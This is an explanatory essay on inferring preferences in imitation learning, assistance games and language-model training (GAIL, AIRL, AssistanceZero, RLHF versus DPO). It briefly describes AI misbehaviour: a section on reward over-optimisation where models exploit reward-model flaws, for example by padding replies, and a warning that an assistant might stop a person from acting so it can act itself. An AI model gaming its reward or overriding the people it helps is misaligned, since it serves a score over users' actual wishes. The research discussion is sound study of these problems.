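IRL usually infers a reward function and then trains a policy on it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that for a broad family of IRL methods, the resulting policy encounters the same situations as the expert and takes the same actions in them about equally often, by the method's own measure. Builders who only want the policy can therefore train it directly to match the expert in this way.

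Their method, GAIL, trains two networks against each other. One, the discriminator, receives situations paired with actions and estimates whether each pair came from the expert or the learner. The other, the learner, acts in the environment and earns a reward whenever the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. A flight assistant might begin by booking many 5 a.m. departures that the traveller would never take. As the discriminator learns to spot these bookings, the assistant earns less reward for them and makes fewer.

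The discriminator's score looks like a reward function, but it does not outlast the training in any useful form. For each pair, the best possible discriminator outputs

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_learner),

where the two terms are how often the expert and the learner produce that pair. Once the learner matches the expert, D is one half for everything. The discriminator then scores every booking the same, and nobody could read the traveller's tastes from it.

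GAIL nevertheless handles the direct-flight case the way the commenter said IRL does. Apart from a small bonus for varied behaviour, it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of mismatch that is 0 for identical behaviour and 0.69 for behaviour with nothing in common. If the discriminator can recognise itineraries that don't connect, the mismatch is 0.32 for an assistant that splits its bookings equally and 0.22 for one that always books the direct flight. Always booking the direct flight therefore scores better than splitting under GAIL, but worse under log loss.

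A system can learn to recover from its mistakes, and to stick to what it can do, without ending up with an estimate of anyone's goal. GAIL and IRL both let the learner try things and score the results, which plain cloning does not, so some of the benefit credited to inferring goals comes from practice.

### AIRL: keeping a reward that works elsewhere

What GAIL gives up is transfer. Its discriminator scores resemblance to an expert in one environment and offers no guidance when the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, redesigned the discriminator so that a reward function would survive. Their method, AIRL, builds it around

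f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The builders keep g as the reward function. The other function, h, is there to absorb how promising each state is as a step towards later rewards, which depends on the environment. The traveller, for example, doesn't want to be in Frankfurt. Frankfurt is valuable to her only while a connecting flight leaves from there. A reward function that gave points for Frankfurt itself would keep sending her there after the airline had cancelled the connection.

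The separation works only under strict conditions, which the documentation of econirl, a software package for estimating such models, lists with a short derivation. AIRL recovers the true reward function, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state, each action has a predictable result, the possible moves link the states closely enough, and the two competing networks reach equilibrium. If g can also depend on actions, it can absorb parts of h again. Real travel breaks at least the condition that actions have predictable results, because flights run late at random.

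To test transfer, Fu and colleagues learned a reward function from demonstrations, changed the environment, and trained a new policy on the frozen reward function. In one test, a point had to reach a target in a maze whose opening had moved to the other side. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot could no longer use two of its legs and needed a new way to move forward. With a reward that depended only on the state, the new policy did nearly as well in the maze as one trained on the true reward. The robot also learned to move forward, but did much worse than one trained on the true reward.

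Policies carried over from GAIL failed both tests, but this is weak evidence for reward functions because those policies were not retrained in the changed environment. The version of AIRL whose reward could depend on actions is a better comparison, because a new policy was trained on that reward in the changed environment, and it still failed. An explicit reward function therefore transfers only if it separates what the expert was after from her way of getting it, and the conditions above show how easily the two can mix.

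### Predicting another driver

Knowing a person's goal can also help a machine predict her, whether or not it is trying to serve her. Choudhury and colleagues studied this with a simulated robot car that starts behind a simulated human driver. The robot has its own reward function, which strongly favours progress and penalises collisions and straying from the lane, but it lacks a model of the other driver. The best strategy is to edge over just far enough that she makes room, and the robot can find this only by predicting how she will respond.

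The study compared three kinds of learner:

- The *theory-of-mind* learner assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as her distance from other cars, her position in the lane and her forward progress. It uses IRL to find the weights, then predicts her by working out what someone with those weights would do.

- The *black-box* learner trains a neural network to predict her actions, with no assumption that she has a goal. One version learns only from recordings. The other alternates between driving and retraining on what happened.

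- The *model-free* learner doesn't model the driver at all. It uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn the robot's own driving policy by trial and error.

In the main experiment, the simulated driver maximised the same sum that the theory-of-mind learner assumed. That learner earned the most reward and needed the least data. The black-box learner that practised came close in reward but needed about a hundred times as much data. The version that had only recordings never learned to pass, probably because the robot's driving provoked responses unlike those in the recordings. Clones have the same problem once they leave the expert's path. PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data again and still did worse.

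The PPO result is weak evidence about goal inference. As Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter, the other learners had an exact model of how the cars move, while PPO had to learn this from scratch. Comparing the theory-of-mind and black-box learners is more informative because they differ mainly in what they assume about the driver.

Choudhury and colleagues then altered the driver in seven ways that made those assumptions false. The theory-of-mind learner stayed ahead after four of the changes: giving her blind spots, making her dislike having a car in her blind spot, making her swerve out of a lane that the robot seemed about to enter, and halving her limits on acceleration and turning. It stayed ahead partly because of the task. A robot that overtakes from behind spends almost no time in the driver's blind spot, so it hardly matters whether the learner accounts for it.

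The other changes favoured the black-box learner. It began to outperform the theory-of-mind learner after 900 samples when the driver minded cars beside her more than cars behind her, and after 500 when she planned one step ahead instead of five. In the second case, the theory-of-mind learner had stopped improving by about 250 samples. At that point it could change lanes and get past, while the black-box learner was still hitting the other car. By 2,500 samples the black-box learner had learned to make the other driver move over, which the theory-of-mind learner never did. The most extreme driver went slowly and stopped completely whenever a car came within two lengths behind her. The theory-of-mind learner barely got past this driver, whereas the black-box learner changed lanes and passed at full speed.

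So a false assumption about a person's goals does little harm while data is scarce, but eventually limits how well the learner can do. The theory-of-mind learner has only a handful of weights to adjust, and none of them can represent panic. The same rigidity helped when the researchers trained the learners on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The theory-of-mind learner did better throughout, even with drivers on whom a retrained black-box learner would have done much better. The exact crossing points mean little outside this task, because the researchers invented the driver's departures from the model.

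Shah expected from this pattern that the first powerful AI systems would be modular, with separate parts for separate jobs, because modular systems excel when data is limited. He expected systems trained end to end to replace them as data and computing power grew, although modular systems might survive on harder tasks. This forecast fits his remark about implicit inference.

The forecast is harder to apply to one person's tastes. A company may have millions of bookings, but a particular traveller makes perhaps forty, and her habits may change before she makes another forty, so data about her will always be scarce. The system needs something to make up for the missing evidence, which could be a hand-written assumption about her goals or what a network has learned from many other travellers.

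### Helping to build a house from a hidden blueprint

The driving study concerns prediction, but in *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared ways of training a system to help. Their test is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at first. The two build a house in a version of Minecraft, a computer game made of blocks, from a blueprint that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games, including the one about lemons and plums, had fewer than twenty possible goals.

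Each correct block that either player places or removes earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point. If the assistant thinks that a block belongs in a certain spot with probability p, placing it there earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which is negative unless p is above one half. An assistant that knows nothing about the house therefore does best to stand still.

PPO learned little beyond this. The researchers gave it a recurrent network, which could in principle have learned to infer the blueprint from the person's actions, as the meta-trained networks did with their tasks, but the assistant built none of the house. They then removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and added a training signal that encouraged placing correct blocks, keeping each change as they added the next. The results below come from 1,000 houses that the assistants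 had not seen in training, with a simulated person as the partner.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 |
| … and reward for its own actions only | 3.5% | 200 |
| … and a signal for correct blocks | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
| AssistanceZero without search when tested | 27.3% | 158 |

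Rewarding the assistant for its own actions brought a modest gain, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting in order to take the actions itself.

They suspected that PPO was failing because it had to learn to guess the blueprint and to act on its guesses at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Points depend partly on what the person does, and even a sensible guess often loses one. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two jobs. A recurrent network reads the history and produces four outputs:

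1. how promising each possible action looks;

2. how much reward to expect from here on;

3. the probability of each type of block at every location in the blueprint;

4. the person's probable next action.

A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero then simulates possible futures. It uses the fourth output to guess what the person will do, and the third to estimate what each move will earn:

R̂(h, a) = Σ_θ p̂(θ | h) × R(a, θ).

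This is the same kind of average as in the table of flight scores, except that here the network estimates the posterior and passes the estimate to the planner. Training adjusts the first output towards the moves that the search selected and the blueprint output towards the true blueprint, which the assistant never receives while it plays.

The simulated person completed 80 per cent of the house with AssistanceZero as its partner, compared with 71 per cent alone, and took about a fifth fewer actions.

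### Choosing someone to practise with

An assistant that practises with simulated people will learn to help real ones only if the simulation is good. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore had to consider again whether to copy people or infer their goals, this time to simulate the human player. They recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, and compared several models of how people build. In the table, prediction error is the average log loss on the actions of people building alone.

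| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Cloning combined with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

You can know what somebody wants and still know little about how they will go about it. The models that simply maximised reward had the right goal, since they were working from the blueprint, but they predicted people badly, building more than three times as much as real people did in the first three minutes.

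The clone, by contrast, predicted individual actions best but finished much less of the house than the people it copied. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. The theory of when cloning suffices gives little reason to expect this clone to succeed, because it had so few sessions to learn from and its network may not have been able to represent five people's habits exactly.

Combining the two, in a method called piKL, worked best overall. piKL starts from the clone's predictions and searches for actions that are both likely for a person and useful for the blueprint. It lost a little accuracy on single actions but came close to people's building speed. It also seemed to produce the best assistants, even when they were tested with other models of the person. The researchers therefore used it for the rest of the study.

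### Against assistants that copy

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by imitation, modeled on how companies train language models. A *pretrained* assistant learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions without blueprints, and acted when it was confident. A *fine-tuned* assistant learned to copy an experienced player who had served as the assistant in half of the 18 recorded sessions.

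Neither the pretrained assistant nor the fine-tuned one helped much when the piKL model was the partner. They built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house, respectively, while AssistanceZero built 26.0 per cent and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179.

The gap is large, but the comparison was uneven. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, although the researchers searched 540 combinations of training settings to get the most from them. AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated partner for as long as the computing budget allowed, and its training used the true blueprints. An assistant trained to copy thousands of expert sessions might have done much better. But expert help is expensive to record, so nine sessions may be a realistic amount, and being able to learn from practice instead is an advantage.

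The ranking was the same with real people. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then, in random order, once alone and once each with the fine-tuned assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human assistant. Participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at an average of 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several remarked on how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

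A single broken block is evidence about the whole wall, and the assistant treated it as such, as one would hope from a system that infers a goal.

### What the blueprint predictor contributed

AssistanceZero has an output that predicts the blueprint, and PPO does not. That prediction helped to train a good policy, but the finished policy could do without it. In the last row of the results for the simulated partner, the researchers switched off the search and let the network's first output choose every action. The assistant still built 27.3 per cent of the house, as much as before, even though the predicted blueprint has no effect on the assistant's actions without search.

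Even its contribution to training is hard to measure, because AssistanceZero differs from PPO in several ways. It searches during training, predicts the person's actions, and learns to predict the blueprint from the right answers rather than from points alone. PPO's extra signal for correct blocks also used the true blueprint, but it rewarded certain actions rather than training PPO to predict the blueprint. A fairer test would give PPO the same blueprint output and no search. The experiments by Humplik and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a separate estimate. The estimate helped in those experiments, but the tasks were far smaller than this one.

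The assistant may still represent the house, and use that estimate to place every block, even when its policy succeeds without search. All four outputs come from one network, and training it to predict blueprints shapes the internal features it also uses to choose actions. Researchers could test this with an activation intervention. They would alter the activations until the blueprint output predicted glass instead of brick at some spot in the wall, then check which block the assistant placed there with search switched off.

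## In training language models, does a separate reward model do better than one implicit in the policy?

AssistanceZero's estimate of the blueprint helped train a policy that could then work without the estimate. Many language models learn in a similar way. Their developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers and use it to train the language model, which can then run without it. Another method trains the language model on the judgements directly. Both methods can start from the same network and the same judgements, so they allow a cleaner comparison of explicit and implicit preferences than the Minecraft experiments did.

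The judgements usually come from many raters, so the preferences here are what those raters tend to favour, not one user's θ.

### Two ways to use the same comparisons

A model that has only learned to predict text needs further training before it makes a good assistant. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe in three stages:

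1. Developers fine-tune the model on good examples of the task. The result is the reference model, π_ref.

2. The reference model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people say which answer they prefer. Developers then take a copy of the model, add a layer that outputs a single score, and train this reward model to score the preferred answers higher.

3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

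The last stage maximises the average of r(x, y) minus a penalty,

β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answer that the reward model learned to judge, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

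Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same reference model and comparisons but trains no reward model and needs no reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

### How the reward model drops out

Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

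σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If one answer is worth a point more than the other, people choose it 73 per cent of the time.

DPO's derivation begins with the policy that RLHF is looking for. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises the average reward minus the penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is far too expensive, so RLHF has to approach this policy by trial and error. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

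r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The reward for an answer is therefore β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The first term is the implicit reward. Two answers to the same prompt share the second term, so it cancels when we put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting prediction of people's choices uses only the policy and the reference model. DPO trains the policy to make this prediction fit the comparisons.

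Suppose the flight assistant is a language model that has only three possible replies to "Get me to Lisbon on Friday", and β is 1:

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest the quick flight | 0.20 | 2 | 0.471 | 0.857 |
| Suggest the cheap flight | 0.50 | 1 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| Ask which matters more | 0.30 | 0 | 0.096 | −1.143 |

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus log Z, which is 1.143. The differences between replies are exactly right, but we can't tell from the implicit rewards whether the replies are good or bad overall. An explicit reward model has the same limitation, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change any of the choices it predicts.

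Suppose training starts from the reference model and a rater prefers the quick flight to the cheap one. Both implicit rewards begin at zero, so the predicted probability of her choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Training then raises the quick flight's probability to 0.30 and lowers the cheap one's to 0.40. Their implicit rewards become 0.405 and −0.223, the predicted probability of her choice rises to 0.652, and the loss falls to 0.427.

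The loss would also be 0.427 if the probabilities were 0.15 and 0.20, because it depends only on their ratio. Both suggestions would then be rarer than before training, and the assistant would ask a question 65 per cent of the time. The question would have the highest implicit reward, though no rater had judged it.

### Why the two methods should agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy under idealised conditions, however few comparisons there are. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of reward functions, the optimisation must be perfect, and the network must be able to represent the best policy.

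It is hard to see how a separate reward model could help. All its information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons, and some of what they contain may be lost in training. Scoring more of the language model's answers adds no new information about those preferences. If RLHF does better in practice, the reason must be that real networks and training differ from the ideal, for example in how they generalize from a limited number of comparisons.

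*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that the two methods are equivalent only under a certain condition. When that condition fails, some other policy has a lower DPO loss than RLHF's target policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the last step of DPO's derivation drops a constraint, so DPO accepts every solution that RLHF accepts and some others. For example, the assistant that mostly asks questions fits the comparison as well as the more sensible policy does, and DPO has no separate reward model to give the question a lower score.

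### Which kind of reward model judges better?

After DPO training, anyone who has the trained model and the reference model can calculate implicit rewards and use them to rank answers. Researchers can therefore test the implicit reward against an explicit reward model on comparisons that neither was trained on.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on three collections of human or AI preferences, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52 per cent of the experiments on new comparisons from the same collection, and in more than 90 per cent of those on other collections. But the margins were small. On those other collections, the implicit reward was 3 per cent less accurate on average and 7 per cent at worst.

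*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, shows a wider gap. A DPO-trained model's implicit reward identified the preferred answer 55 per cent of the time, a little better than chance, while several explicit reward models scored between 62 and 70 per cent. The models were trained on different data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the two designs than the controlled experiments are.

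Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They gave both kinds of model the same starting network, data and loss, so that only the way they calculated the score differed. The explicit model calculates it from the network's internal summary of the whole answer. The implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of the specific tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer.

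Suppose raters prefer "Yes, that connection is too tight" to "No, you'll be fine". The network's internal summary of "I agree, you would miss it" probably resembles its summary of the first answer, so an explicit model that learns to score one highly will tend to score the other highly too. An implicit model can raise the first answer's reward only by making its tokens more probable. Because probabilities must sum to one, making "Yes" more likely as the first word makes "I" less likely, and the paraphrase can lose reward. Razin and colleagues derive this effect from the equations for a single training step. They also prove that, when answers are one token long and the internal summaries are frozen, an implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50 per cent on tokens it never trained on.

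They then trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2 per cent of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had taught them to prefer the wrong paraphrase.

The results on ordinary data were less extreme. These are average accuracies for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

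| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row shows that, after training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better than the explicit ones at judging maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. This needn't contradict Lin and colleagues, whose unfamiliar collections were mostly chat, web answers and summaries. But it means that explicit reward models generalise better only to some kinds of novelty, such as new wordings.

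The studies disagree about how the two types of reward model compare on familiar data. Lin and colleagues found that they tied, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points on chat. Swamy and colleagues also found that explicit models predicted held-out preferences better. The size of the gap probably depends on the models and training settings as well as on the type of reward.

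### Does a better judge produce a better model?

Developers mostly want a reward model so that they can train a good language model, but accuracy in judging responses is an unreliable guide to how good the trained model will be. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared the accuracy of implicit rewards with the quality of the same models' summaries and found no discernible relationship among models of the same size.

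Lin and colleagues tested the judges' usefulness more directly with iterative DPO. In each round, the language model writes new answers, a reward model picks out good and bad ones, and DPO trains the language model on the resulting pairs. The only difference between the two versions was whether the explicit or the implicit reward did the picking. The measure was how often a 2-billion-parameter model's answers beat GPT-4's, after a correction for length:

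| Judge | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Both versions trained on fresh answers, so fresh answers alone can't explain why the explicit reward model did better. Fresh answers did help a little even when the reward model was implicit. The experiment used only one small model and one benchmark, but it tests fresh answers and an explicit reward model separately, while most comparisons of RLHF and DPO change both at once.

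Swamy and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on summarising Reddit posts. They used DPO throughout, so that a difference between PPO and DPO as optimisers could not explain the results. The offline version trained on human comparisons. The online version generated 25 new summaries for each post, had an explicit reward model rank them, and trained on the best and the worst. The reward model started from the same network as the offline version and trained on the same comparisons.

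The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same when both had less data. An online round also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements. The existing judgements evidently contained information about people's preferences that offline DPO had not used.

Experiments gave little support to several obvious explanations. Running offline DPO for twice as long did not close the gap, and nearly tripling the number of online training examples barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Some researchers had suggested that reward models benefit from more varied data than policies can use, but the online round still helped when every comparison came from a single model's summaries. Swamy and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out these explanations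 entirely.

### Judging an answer and producing one

They favour the explanation that judging is often easier to learn than producing, just as a traveller can judge itineraries she could not have found herself. A reward model only has to learn what makes an itinerary good. Reinforcement learning, or another online method, can then search for a policy that does well by that standard. DPO has to learn the policy directly from the comparisons, and the policy may be much more complicated than the standard.

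This is Ng and Russell's old argument that a reward function describes a task more succinctly than a policy does. One objection is that the reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so it is just as large and could learn something just as complicated. Swamy and colleagues reply that even large networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model chose summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

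Their explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than producing, and they tested this in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which take hardly any planning to write. The online round improved the win rate by about one point at most.

- They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words match a human-written summary in the same order. A perfect judge would have to know the human summary, and anything that knew it could simply copy it out. The online round brought no improvement.

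Both of these risky predictions came true, which is good evidence for the explanation. The first test is less decisive than it looks, because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the comparisons cover a larger share of them. This better coverage might have narrowed the gap even if the explanation were wrong.

Razin and colleagues dispute the related claim that implicit reward models judge answers badly because they must also learn to produce good ones. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, and are much easier to check than to find. The implicit models judged new routes correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but could not produce a single correct route.

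This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the route gets a high implicit reward of β × log 1,000, or about 6.9β, even though the model will almost never give it as an answer.

The two papers can both be right. Razin and colleagues explain why implicit rewards are less accurate, while Swamy and colleagues explain why models trained with DPO give worse answers. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of producing answers may contribute to those worse answers. The experiment on routes also bears on the older question of what an implicit learner contains, because the model's probabilities held an almost perfect record of which answers its trainers wanted, and nobody could have discovered that by reading its answers.

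### When DPO keeps up

In the original paper on DPO, Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO did, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

A recent set of results shows how much the answer depends on the starting point. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared DPO with an objective that it calls "direct reward", using models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The figures show how often each trained model beat the original model of its family, leaving out ties:

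| Model and starting point | DPO | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, after supervised fine-tuning | 54.2% | 75.9% |
| Qwen, original model | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemma, original model | 47.1% | 68.4% |

DPO did better only in the first row. Even there, supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought Qwen to 79.0 per cent, so DPO added little. The two methods were also never compared directly.

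Model size also affects which method does better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared training methods under identical conditions and found that, at 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another) beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points. But the ranking of methods changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Since the other experiments here used models of at most about 8 billion parameters, their results may not hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

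DPO also uses fewer resources, because it doesn't generate answers during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that it is less affected by random noise and can learn from answers that another model wrote, although a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher reward. DPO saves the most when each attempt at a task takes many resources. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues for using it to train research agents, which would otherwise have to run long online searches throughout training. The training data included about 21,000 pairs of attempts, which a separate language model had scored for qualities such as logical consistency and factual correctness. The method therefore still relied on an explicit judge, but only before DPO began.

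Because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens, it also assigns part of the credit to each step of an answer, which an ordinary reward model can't do so easily. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that this yields step-by-step scores from labels that only mark whole answers as correct or incorrect. Explicit models that score individual steps typically need people or programs to label those steps.

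Researchers are now trying to get the benefits of both separate and implicit reward models. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO with an explicit preference model consistently beat offline DPO, and that the explicit model judged newly generated answers more accurately. The paper proposes an offline method meant to keep some of this advantage, because repeatedly generating and labelling answers is expensive.

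### Too much of a good score

A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and a language model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. If raters slightly favoured longer replies, the reward model may reward length itself, and the flight assistant will learn to pad its replies with unnecessary details, such as descriptions of airport lounges. This is called reward over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off or falls.

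Measuring it with people would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in their place. It labelled the data for a second reward model, the proxy, and they tracked the gold score while optimising against the proxy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b log d),

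where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its data. The curve rises until log d reaches a/b − 1 and then falls. A little optimisation against an imperfect reward model helps, and too much does harm.

DPO is also prone to over-optimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods, using seven settings of β. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF fitted these results well. With weak penalties (low β), models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The decline was worst in the smallest models. Correcting for length did not prevent it,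 so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

The cause may be different in DPO. In RLHF, the reward model has to score answers unlike any it trained on, and it sometimes scores bad ones highly. DPO never scores new answers during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues think its problem is that the comparisons don't constrain the policy enough, as with the single comparison given to the assistant that mostly asked questions.

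*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives a more formal reason to treat separate and implicit reward models alike. A policy trained with DPO is optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty. If that reward is a poor estimate of what people want, the policy is already optimised for the poor estimate. Training without a separate reward model therefore still risks learning the wrong preferences, and developers lose the easiest place to look for the mistake.

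### What trains a language model in 2026

Writing in early 2025, Swamy and colleagues observed that the most capable models almost always came from the two-stage procedure, with a reward model and online reinforcement learning. They added that models built for complex reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, also learned from attempts they generated during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, lists explicit and implicit reward models, direct preference losses, group-based methods such as GRPO, and feedback from AI systems as parts of one broad design space. It says that methods like DPO have not made RLHF obsolete, but it doesn't establish how often the leading companies use each method.

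The signal that guides training can now come from several places, and they differ in how explicitly they represent what people want:

- **A learned reward model** holds its estimate in a component that developers can test on any answer, although its weights are no easier to read than those of other networks.

- **A written rubric** states the standard in words, and a language model grades answers against it. Rafailov and colleagues described an early version in 2023, in which a short text was the only human guidance for generating comparisons about qualities such as harmlessness. The rubric is readable, but the grader still has to interpret it.

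- **An automatic check** gives a reward when a program confirms that an answer is right, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. The builders specify what counts as success, so the reward needs no inference about anyone's preferences.

A program could check that the flight assistant's connections are long enough and the fare is within budget, but not whether the traveller would rather leave at dawn or pay £40 more. Razin and colleagues note that rules can rarely measure the quality of answers in real applications, which is why developers still need learned judges.

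These sources also combine easily. A reward model can label the pairs for DPO, as in the iterative experiments, so an explicit estimate of preferences may have strongly shaped a model even if its last stage of training was DPO.

### When training is over

RLHF uses the reward model to adjust the language model's weights, and afterwards the language model can answer questions without it. Such a system is explicit by design during training but doesn't need a preference component once it is in use. Some systems do keep the reward model running. In the simplest case, the language model writes several answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Developers can then change which answer the user gets by changing only the reward model. In systems that don't keep it running, they have to train the language model again.

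Anyone with the reference model can calculate an implicit reward from the finished model's probabilities, but this doesn't show that the finished model has a reward function. The calculation works for almost any policy, however it came about, as long as the policy gives no probability to answers that the reference model would never produce. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that every such policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, which means the result holds for a model that training pushed in a random direction as well as for one that learned what people like.

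The implicit reward is therefore much like the utility functions that an observer can write down for any behaviour. It is more useful than most of them because it can rank answers the model would hardly ever give, and researchers can check those rankings against people's choices. But it is only another way of writing the model's probabilities, so nobody can correct it without changing the model's behaviour.

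## Do language models form beliefs about what a user wants?

DPO's implicit reward reflects what raters in general prefer. A language model that books flights also has to learn from the conversation what a particular traveller prefers. An ideal predictor would learn this as if it were updating a probability for each possible set of preferences θ. Researchers call such a set of probabilities a model's "belief" about the user, without implying that it resembles a human belief.

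### Five rounds with a stranger

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested how close real models come to this ideal. They adapted a flight-booking task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), in which an assistant kept an explicit posterior over a traveller's preference weights and updated it based on what she said. In the new version, the model's only evidence of her preferences is her choices.

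Each game has five rounds. In each round, the model receives three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. A simulated traveller then reveals which flight she wanted. For each feature, she strongly or weakly prefers high values, strongly or weakly prefers low values, or has no preference. This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 travellers excluding the one with no preferences. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights without revealing the answers.

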